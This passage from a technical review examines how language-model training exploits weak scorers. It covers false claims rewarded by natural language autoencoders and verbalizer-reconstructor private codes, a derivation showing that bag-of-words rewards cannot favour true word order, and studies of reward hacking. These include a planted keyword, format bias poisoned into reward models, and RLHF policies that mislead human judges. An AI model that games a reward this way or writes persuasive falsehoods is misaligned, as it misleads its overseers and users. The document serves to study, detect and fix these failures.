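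Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this point as a philosophical argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that the description is correct about what the activation does. The training objective rewards only successful reconstruction.

#### Why the score hardly moves

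The geometry of the score explains the result in more detail. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token of the description moves the reconstruction by only about 1.6 degrees, and nearly at right angles to the existing error. For angles this small, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good estimate of the new error:

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 .$$

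The error thus grows by about 0.06 degrees, the same as the average Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one false claim. Using another conversation's description increases the error by nearly 24 degrees, which is large enough to show in every comparison. The effect of a single false claim is so small that the irrelevant effects of changing a word can easily hide it.

A light paraphrase, which keeps every claim, increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as the false claim did. The scorer fails the test at the end of the previous section, because it penalizes a true description in new words more than a false one in nearly the same words.

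Dingeto found a similar insensitivity on web pages. Replacing a specific claim with a false alternative lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the test also missed most topics known to be in the activation.

#### What these tests leave open

Denamganaï's test assumes that the verbalizer's original claim is true, which is generous for a verbalizer of this kind. On other texts, Lek and colleagues' judge found 93% of the released Qwen verbalizer's claims unsupported or contradicted. If the original is false, the test compares two false claims, and a reader has no reason to prefer either. Suppose that only a fifth of the original claims were true. A scorer that always recognized those and guessed on the rest would win 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the comparisons, almost exactly the observed 60.2%. The reconstruction moved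 so little that such a perfect scorer is unlikely, but the 60.2% alone doesn't rule it out. A better test would alter only claims that had first been checked against the conversation.

The activation may also lack the relevant detail. It comes from one layer at one token and may not record whether a question several sentences earlier was about trademarks or copyright. If it doesn't, the verbalizer should not have stated the detail, but the reconstructor cannot determine which version is right. Dingeto's measurements support this explanation. After a correction for guessing, simple classifiers could recover specific facts from the activations about 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the general sense.

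An edit to a description can have little effect on the score and still change the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that offered a reward for even numbers, then asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. They edited the description of one activation to mention a penalty instead of a reward, ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the outputs. Adding this difference to the model's activation, at a chosen strength, made odd answers more common and worked better than adding a random direction. A similar edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme in a poem about half the time.

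The reconstructor evidently distinguishes some words in a way that has the expected effect on the model. Šekrst and Geld caution that the difference in the reward experiment may act like an added instruction that even numbers are penalized, without showing that the original activation contained a belief about rewards. Either way, the reconstruction changed in a meaningful direction. The reward doesn't capture this because it measures only the distance to the true activation.

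### Anthropic's evidence that true claims matter more

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a result that seems to support their reward. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions from the Opus 4.6 verbalizer into claims and check each claim against the source text, then deleted the claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one.

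This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses information connected with the source. It also comes from a much larger model than the tests by Denamganaï and Dingeto used, so the reconstructor for Opus 4.6 may be more sensitive to detail. But deleting "the user asks about trademark compliance" removes the whole subject of law, while changing "trademark" to "copyright" keeps it. A scorer that responded only to topic could produce both of Anthropic's results, because true claims fit the topic best, related falsehoods fit it fairly well and unrelated ones don't fit at all.

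The effect was also inconsistent within individual texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. They suggest also judging a claim's reliability by whether it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. True claims recurred more often than false ones.

If the reward strongly favored truth, the share of false claims should fall during training. In Anthropic's runs, it stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with the fraction of variance explained (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Because the index combines two problems, these correlations don't show how closely false claims alone track the variance explained. Still, both studies found better reconstruction without better accuracy.

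The descriptions still became more useful in other ways. In Lek and colleagues' runs, a language model that saw only the description answered 78% to 84% of questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, correctly. They also compared descriptions of closely related sources, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The matching description made the correct answer more probable than the other one did, and this advantage grew early in training. The descriptions therefore contained specific information about their sources. But a separate language model read the descriptions in this test, so the result doesn't show that the reconstructor would give a lower score to a description with Alice and Bob reversed.

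### A reconstructor that learns with the verbalizer

A reconstructor trained on one verbalizer's descriptions can learn that verbalizer's habits, including its errors. If the verbalizer always writes "mirror" when the activation comes from a story about a compass, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild the compass activation from "mirror", which raises the score even though the description is false.

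Dingeto observed this in a small artificial setting where the truth was known. A program generated stories from a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, and Dingeto trained small language models on them. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's description placed her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word lowered the score by about a tenth, so the reconstructor was using these false words. Dingeto calls them private codes and found them in all five runs of the standard training.

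To check whether the codes were private, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with an independent reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. For the kinds of detail affected by codes, the share of claims that mattered to the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, so the false words were useful only to the reconstructor that had learned their private meaning. True claims still mattered, and they should have lost their effect too if the second reconstructor had merely been worse.

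Dingeto ran this test only in the artificial setting. Denamganaï argues that private conventions can't explain the failure on the released Qwen pair, because paraphrases by an outside model did so little harm. But the paraphrases were meant to preserve every claim. A false mention of a "mirror" would normally survive paraphrasing or translation into French, and so would the code. These tests are good at finding codes in synonym choice or odd phrasing, but they can miss codes in the claims themselves.

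Denamganaï describes two other experiments that are closer to Dingeto's test. Anurin gave descriptions from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. They remained usable, but the loss was equivalent to undoing roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Part of that improvement may therefore be specific to the original pair, although activations also differ between models. Zhang and Turner started one autoencoder from deliberately implausible descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal version, but a judge considered only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%. A reconstructor trained alongside such a verbalizer can evidently reconstruct activations almost as well from implausible descriptions.

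### Changes to the reward

Choosing among finished descriptions doesn't solve the problem of false claims. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%. Most proposed remedies therefore change the training.

#### Checking facts against the source

The forum post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* adds a second term to the reward. A program extracts the names and numbers from a description and calculates the share that appear in the source text. If the description mentions "Jake" and "17" but only "Jake" appears in the source, the term is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the fraction of variance explained went from 0.413 to 0.419.

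This suggests that the reconstructor did not depend on false names, since it did just as well when more of the names were real. A panel of ten language models preferred the new descriptions to the old ones 83.6% of the time. But the new term is itself a keyword test, because it checks only whether a name occurs in the source and ignores what the description says about the person. If nouns counted as names, "The placebo outperformed the drug" would get full marks against a source that said the opposite. A verbalizer could also raise the share of names found in the source by leaving out doubtful ones.

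Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model, which can evaluate whole claims, as the fact-checker. They rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized verifiably false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they limited it to the last 50 of 550 steps. With that limit, the share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially.

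The vagueness is understandable, since a vague description is seldom wrong. A less obvious problem is that the most interesting contents of an activation may be absent from the text. In one test, Bazzani and Mossing inserted a concept into the model's activations and checked whether the verbalizer mentioned it. It did so less often after the factual training, possibly because a judge who compares the description with the source would treat such a mention as an error. The same could happen with a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, which is what Anthropic wants these descriptions to reveal.

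Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer both activations from many layers and a summary of earlier positions. With all the changes combined, their autoencoder for Qwen3-8B did better than the original method on most of their tests. They found that some abilities declined after the first 100 steps even though the reconstruction reward kept improving. These included mentioning a plausible method for a mathematics problem and revealing the period in which a book was written. Such information may improve the reconstruction too little to be worth including in a short description.

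#### Rewarding likelihood instead of distance

Lek and colleagues keep the idea of reconstruction but change how they score it. For a given description, they show that the lowest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert ,$$

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have led to that description. Other differences between those activations have no effect on the reward.

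Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right cancel out, so their average is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The best possible error is therefore 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for a true and informative statement.

Their method, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise using the description. If the noisy activation lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out "up". The reward combines the errors at many noise levels and approximates how probable the true activation is given the description.

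| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, original reward | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the source, original reward | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5, 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The share of unsupported claims fell by 9 to 17 points, but most claims were still unsupported. The descriptions remained about as useful. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward favors predicting the activation rather than agreeing with the source, so a false word can still earn credit if it helps the prediction. Their results also depend on the judgments of a single language model.

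#### Training on false alternatives

Denamganaï proposes the most direct remedy, rewarding the pair for scoring a true description above a closely matched false one. The released reconstructor may already contain some of the necessary information. A small classifier trained on its output distinguished original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones 90% of the time, versus 53% for the ordinary score. But Denamganaï had not yet tested the classifier on descriptions with one false claim or trained an autoencoder with the new reward.

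#### Making facts easier to verify

Dingeto changes the model under study and keeps the reward the same. The method, called RECAP, adds simple predictors during the model's training so that chosen facts remain easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, the improvement was only partial. With RECAP, 44% of the words that the verbalizer claimed were in the text appeared there, compared with 6% without it.

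RECAP may be more useful for checking descriptions with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly. Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M by replacing a true word in a description with a false one. A random false word lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173, but when Dingeto searched for the false word that scored best, it lowered the score by only 0.022, so anyone relying on the score could easily be deceived. The probe still ranked true words above these chosen false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% without it.

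This protection covers only the words chosen in advance. For other words, the probe did no better with RECAP than without it. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto continued training the model without the extra predictors.

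## What happens when a model is trained against a reward that reads only words

If a false claim barely changes the reward, training on that reward can do little to remove the claim. We can work out the effect exactly in the extreme case, where the reward depends on the prompt and on which words the answer contains, but not on their order.

### What the best possible policy looks like

With the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the quantity to maximize for a prompt x is

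$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The best possible policy is

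$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Physicists have long known the formula for π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

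Now let the reward depend only on the prompt and the bag of words b(y). If two answers y₁ and y₂ have the same bag, their exponential factors are equal and cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}.$$

When a reward depends only on which words a text contains, training can make a set of words more or less common, but it leaves the proportions of the different arrangements of those words as they were in the starting model. Training therefore doesn't make a true arrangement more likely relative to a false one that uses the same words.

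### The drug sentences again

Suppose the starting model writes the true sentence "The drug outperformed the placebo" with probability 0.06 and the false sentence "The placebo outperformed the drug" with probability 0.02. All other answers have a total probability of 0.92. The reward is 2 for any answer with this bag of words and 0 for everything else. Training with β = 1 multiplies the probabilities of the two sentences by e² ≈ 7.39 and then divides all the probabilities by Z ≈ 1.51. The table also shows other values of β.

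| | True sentence | Role-swapped sentence | All else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.920 |
| β = 2 | 0.143 | 0.048 | 0.809 |
| β = 1 | 0.293 | 0.098 | 0.609 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.207 | 0.174 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.747 | 0.249 | 0.004 |

At β = 1, the false sentence is almost five times as common as before. The average reward has risen from 0.16 to 0.78, so anyone watching only the reward would think training had gone well. As β approaches 0, the true sentence's share of the output approaches 75% and the false sentence's approaches 25%. If only the true sentence had earned the reward of 2, training at β = 1 would have raised its probability to 0.320 and lowered the false sentence's to 0.014.

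The true sentence does better in this example only because the starting model already gave it a higher probability than the false one. If the report says that the placebo did better, but the starting model still gives the more usual claim a higher probability, the same training raises the probability of the false sentence from 0.06 to 0.293.

The starting model also keeps the text fluent. "Placebo the outperformed drug the" gets the full reward of 2, but if the starting model writes it once in a billion answers, the trained policy writes it about five times in a billion. Fluent output is therefore not evidence that the reward model is sensitive to grammar.

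Without a KL penalty, a list of the words gets the same reward as a sentence, so any mixture of arrangements is optimal and the outcome depends on the training algorithm. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number (a logit) per answer, a gradient step raises that number in proportion to the answer's current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. The true sentence starts out three times as likely, so its number rises three times as fast and it pulls further ahead. A false sentence with the same starting probability would pull ahead just as quickly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces the tendency to settle on a few outcomes to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty merely opposes. Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the proportions may drift even with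 a penalty.

Best-of-n selection has the same weakness. In 74% of sets of 16 samples from the starting model, at least one sample has the rewarded words. If the developer breaks ties at random, the selected answer is false in a quarter of those sets, so the false sentence rises from 2% of answers to about 18%.

Most real reward models respond to word order to some extent. If one answer scores δ points higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(δ/β). If the role-swapped sentence scores 1.8 instead of 2, the true sentence becomes 3.7 times as common as the false one at β = 1, and 22 times as common at β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, a small but reliable sensitivity to meaning can therefore have a large effect, but so can a small bonus for an irrelevant word.

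### Captions trained against an image-matching score

Some image captioning models are trained against CLIP, a scorer that is weak on word order. CLIP was trained on images and text from the web, and it scores how well a caption matches a picture. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier analyses in which CLIP matched objects to images much as a bag-of-words model would, and its scores changed little when words were swapped.

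*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes a captioning policy trained with this score as its reward. One of its captions started sensibly, with rows of planes parked outside a terminal window, but ended "motion position area motionn". The policy scored 11.2 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with captions written by people, compared with 124.9 for a policy trained on CIDEr itself. But when a retrieval model used the captions to find their images, it ranked the right image first for 42.5% of them, compared with 20.9% for the CIDEr-trained policy and 29.5% for human captions. The retrieval model was another version of CLIP, so it may have had the same weaknesses as the reward.

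The training objective had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so we would expect broken grammar from the derivation. Without that penalty, nothing prevents disordered text, even though a words-only reward doesn't specifically reward it.

### A planted keyword

In these captions, nobody controlled which words the scorer favored. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the AI company chose the word itself. It trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, for 100 steps on short writing tasks. The reward was

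$$(1-w)\cdot\text{visible} + w\cdot\text{hidden},$$

where the visible part measured how well a response followed the instructions, and the hidden part was 1 if it contained a particular word, such as "silver". The prompts never mentioned the hidden reward.

The company tested whether rare words were safe by asking for a story about an ancient forest and rewarding a different word in each run.

| Hidden word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
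|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks just take longer to learn. The formula for π* partly supports this, since any answer with a probability above zero can become more common. But a policy can only learn from answers it writes. At 128 responses per step, a run produces about 12,800 responses, so a word that appears once in a million stories would probably never come up. The starting rates are also uncertain. They match counts of 535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 in 640 stories, so the figure for "Tuesday" may be based on a single story.

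The difficulty of the visible task mattered too. In these runs the hidden word was "silver", and the visible reward combined checks such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences.

| How responses earned the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps until half contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
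| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The policy learned the keyword fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved. In both situations, all the responses to a prompt earn about the same visible reward, so "silver" accounts for most of the difference in their total reward. When the policy can still improve at the task, the two rewards compete. The policy also adopted "silver" more readily after the company added a rule against words containing the letter "v", even though "silver" breaks that rule. This happened because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the rule made the visible reward hard to raise.

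The keyword took off sooner when the prompt told the models not to write about metals. This happened at step 41 instead of step 64 in the 1-billion-parameter model, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in a 3-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "not". When the prompt allowed the models to optimize for any pattern that scored, the keyword took off at step 51 in the smaller model, but the larger one did not adopt it within 100 steps. The company gives one figure per condition, so differences of around ten steps could be chance.

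These experiments show how a policy finds a rewarded word, but they don't measure how often learned reward models have such a flaw. None of the visible checks depends on a response's meaning, so a response about exercise could pass them all and be entirely false.

### A few biased comparisons

A reward model can learn a similar bonus from its training data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied bold type and lists, whose formatting marks would show up in a bag of words. After removing samples with these formats, they had about 71,600 preference pairs, to which they added a few in which only the preferred answer had the format. They then tested each reward model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in format.

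| Pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each figure comes from a reward model with only that format added. The last row corresponds to about 500 pairs. These pairs have such a large effect because their two answers differ only in format, so the loss can fall only if the reward model learns to use the format.

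Using a reward model biased towards bold type and lists to choose the best of 256 answers, instead of taking a single answer, raised the share of answers with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started with a model that rarely used bold type and a reward model whose data contained 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. They compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with DPO, which trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers. In one-round DPO, the reward model scored only the starting model's answers. In three-round DPO, the updated policy wrote new answers for each round.

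| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Policies that wrote new answers during training exploited the bias more, as expected from the formula. A policy has to produce bold text before it can learn that bold text raises its reward, and each round gives it more examples to learn from.

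The rising win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to general instructions, suggests that the policies also improved, though some of the rise may come from the same bias. GPT-4 judges that benchmark, and in the study's own test GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of an answer 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The added pairs also don't explain the whole rise in formatting. In a related experiment with a different starting model, training against the reward model without those pairs also increased the use of both formats.

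### A scorer that never received the evidence

A policy may also learn to write persuasive falsehoods because the reward model never gets the text needed to check them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that training on human preferences made models more convincing to people but no more accurate. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, and the policy had to choose between two answers to each question and argue for its choice.

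In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model had received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy had received only the beginning of the story, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to determine the answer in 86% to 89% of cases. When they repeated the training, the policy ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

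This reward model is blind in a different way from a words-only scorer. It could use word order perfectly and still be unable to tell which answer the story supports. If s is the story and q the question with its two answers, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid s,q) \propto \pi_0(y\mid s,q)\,\exp\!\big(r(q,y)/\beta\big).$$

The exponential factor is the same for every story, so the reward can't favor an answer because it is true of this one.

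Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. With the new model and prompts but without the full story, accuracy stayed near chance.

The missing text thus explains most of the difference in accuracy. It doesn't fully explain the reward hacking, which the researchers define as reward rising while accuracy falls. The hacking had already disappeared with the new model and prompts, even when the story was missing, so their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible is too strong. They also tested only one of the paper's settings and did not repeat its study with human judges.

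The original authors replied that they had withheld the story deliberately, to imitate people who don't have time to read a long document before judging an answer. They said that they had neither prompted the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception, and that shortened inputs are common in practice. Their argument about busy judges is reasonable, and a reward model that hasn't seen the story may be a fair stand-in for such people. But it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the story too, since a policy that can't find the right answer can gain little reward by being honest.

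The reversed-report test from the earlier sections can usually distinguish a reward model that never received the report from one that received it but used it poorly. If swapping the report leaves every score identical to the last digit, the report probably never reached the reward model, because different input text almost always changes a network's output at least slightly. If the scores change a little but the ranking doesn't follow the report, the reward model received the report and used it poorly. Printing the reward model's exact input shows for certain whether the report was included.

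### Weak scorers that do no harm, and better ones that do

A low keyword-bag ceiling means that a words-only scorer must often be wrong, but it doesn't prove that a policy will exploit the errors. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as the reward, which measures the short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU uses some local word order, but like ROUGE it can easily give a false sentence a high score. The role-swapped drug sentence still matches three of the four neighboring pairs of words in the true one.

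BLEU with five reference answers agreed with people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with about 76% to 78% for two strong reward models and 65.1% for a rule that always picked the longer answer. Policies trained on BLEU did about as well as policies trained on one of the reward models.

| Starting model | Before training | Random reward | BLEU | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
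| Qwen2.5, 3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 29.1 | not tested | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The numbers are averages over four tests of instruction-following. Ordinary mistakes usually change the words, for example by giving the wrong date, so overlap with a good reference answer catches many of them. The policies started from competent models and trained for one pass over 5,000 prompts. Longer training might have exposed more of BLEU's flaws. BLEU agreed poorly with the reward models on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different from one another.

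A reward model that reads word order can still be hacked through other features of the text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such a model might rank every role-swapped pair correctly and still score a wrong answer with an apology above a correct answer without one.

### Repeating the controls during training

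A reward model's accuracy on the original controls may also stop reflecting its accuracy on the policy's answers as the policy changes. Suppose a reward model ranks all role-swapped pairs correctly except those containing a comparison such as "no worse than", where it guesses. If 5% of the starting model's answers contain such a comparison, its accuracy is 97.5%. If training raises the share to 60%, its accuracy on the policy's own answers falls to 70%, while its accuracy on the original test set remains 97.5%.

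Testers should therefore build new controls from the policy's current answers at short, regular intervals, and keep scoring the old ones for comparison. In Prime Intellect's runs, the share of responses with "silver" rose from almost zero to about half in roughly 20 steps, so a check every 50 steps could have missed the whole rise. The differences in hidden reward between responses to the same prompt were largest within two steps of the takeoff. If the keyword is unknown, testers can't measure the hidden reward, but they can track how often each word occurs. A word can become more common without being rewarded, however. Rewarding "Tuesday" also raised the share of forest stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points, because the policy began to write a different kind of story.

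Some familiar controls become harder to interpret. If the policy has started to write lists of keywords, shuffling them hardly changes the score even when the reward model is sensitive to order, because the lists have little order to begin with. A small gap between the original and shuffled scores is then better evidence about the policy than about the reward model. Someone also has to read a sample of the answers, or check them against the source.

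*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring of this kind in a commercial video search engine. A language model rewrites users' queries, and its reward comes from the model that scores how relevant each video is. The team retrains the language model every week. An automatic gate releases a new version only if three measures related to the reward improve and four others stay in their normal range, including the length of the rewrites and how predictable their words are. Over 20 weekly cycles, the gate accepted 16 versions. It also caught a policy whose rewrites were growing longer, which would have passed on the reward-related measures alone. The team then added a mild penalty for length. None of the four additional measures would catch a role-swapped sentence, because its length and vocabulary are normal.

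### Fixing the reward

One remedy is to add role-swapped pairs to the reward model's training data, since only a model that uses word order can learn from them. As in testing, each pair should appear with both the original and the reversed report. The format-bias study suggests that a few hundred well-chosen pairs can noticeably change a reward model, but more role-swapped pairs may be needed because bold type is much easier to recognize than who outperformed whom. Training for equal scores on paraphrases is not a substitute, because a reward model can pass the paraphrase test and still fail the role-swap test.

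Randomly shuffled text is easier to produce, but it teaches a reward model to recognize grammatical text, not accurate descriptions. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* trained CLIP's text component to recognize captions whose words had been repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled, and added the resulting grammar score to the reward. The policy's CIDEr score rose from 11.2 to 71.0. People preferred its captions to those of a CIDEr-trained policy by 51% to 31%, with the rest tied. When asked which caption better described the relations between objects, however, they preferred it by only 49% to 40%, and it was level with a policy trained to imitate human captions. The weaker result on relations makes sense because the grammar score depends only on the caption, so it can penalize a scrambled sentence but not a fluent one that has the dog chasing the cat when the picture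 shows the reverse.

Rewarding text to which the starting model assigns high probability has the same limitation. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests edits to users' images. Its preference score could favor malformed or repetitive suggestions, so the developers added rewards for likelihood, valid output, suitable length and variety. These keep the suggestions readable, but the likelihood reward would favor a false statement over a true one if the false one were more fluent.

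A separate fact check can penalize false statements directly, without a new reward model. In the drug example, subtracting 2 points from the false sentence's score lowers that sentence's probability to 0.014, the same result as with a reward model that reads the text. The check must compare whole statements with the report, not just names. It also encourages the policy to make fewer or vaguer claims, as happened with the fact-checking reward for descriptions of activations, so it needs to be combined with a reward for being informative.

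Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's mistakes. Moratelli and colleagues took the faulty captions that policies had learned to write for CLIP-based rewards and trained CLIP to treat them as mismatched with their images. With one type of image encoder, policies trained on the original CLIP score repeated an average of 11.8 words per caption. The average fell to 2.7 with the retrained scorer, compared with 1.4 for CIDEr training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model continuously, using the policy's internal states to follow changes in its output.

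Retraining the reward model can fix hacks that nobody predicted, which a fixed set of role-swapped pairs can't. But it corrects only errors that the new training examples reveal. If all the bad examples are repetitive, the reward model can learn to reject repetition and still miss reversed roles. A reward model that learns alongside the policy can also learn the policy's private codes, as the activation reconstructors did, so the new examples need labels from people or a check against the source.

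None of these changes to the reward model's training helps if the evidence is missing from the model's input. In the QuALITY experiment, the reward model had to be given the story before it could learn to use it.
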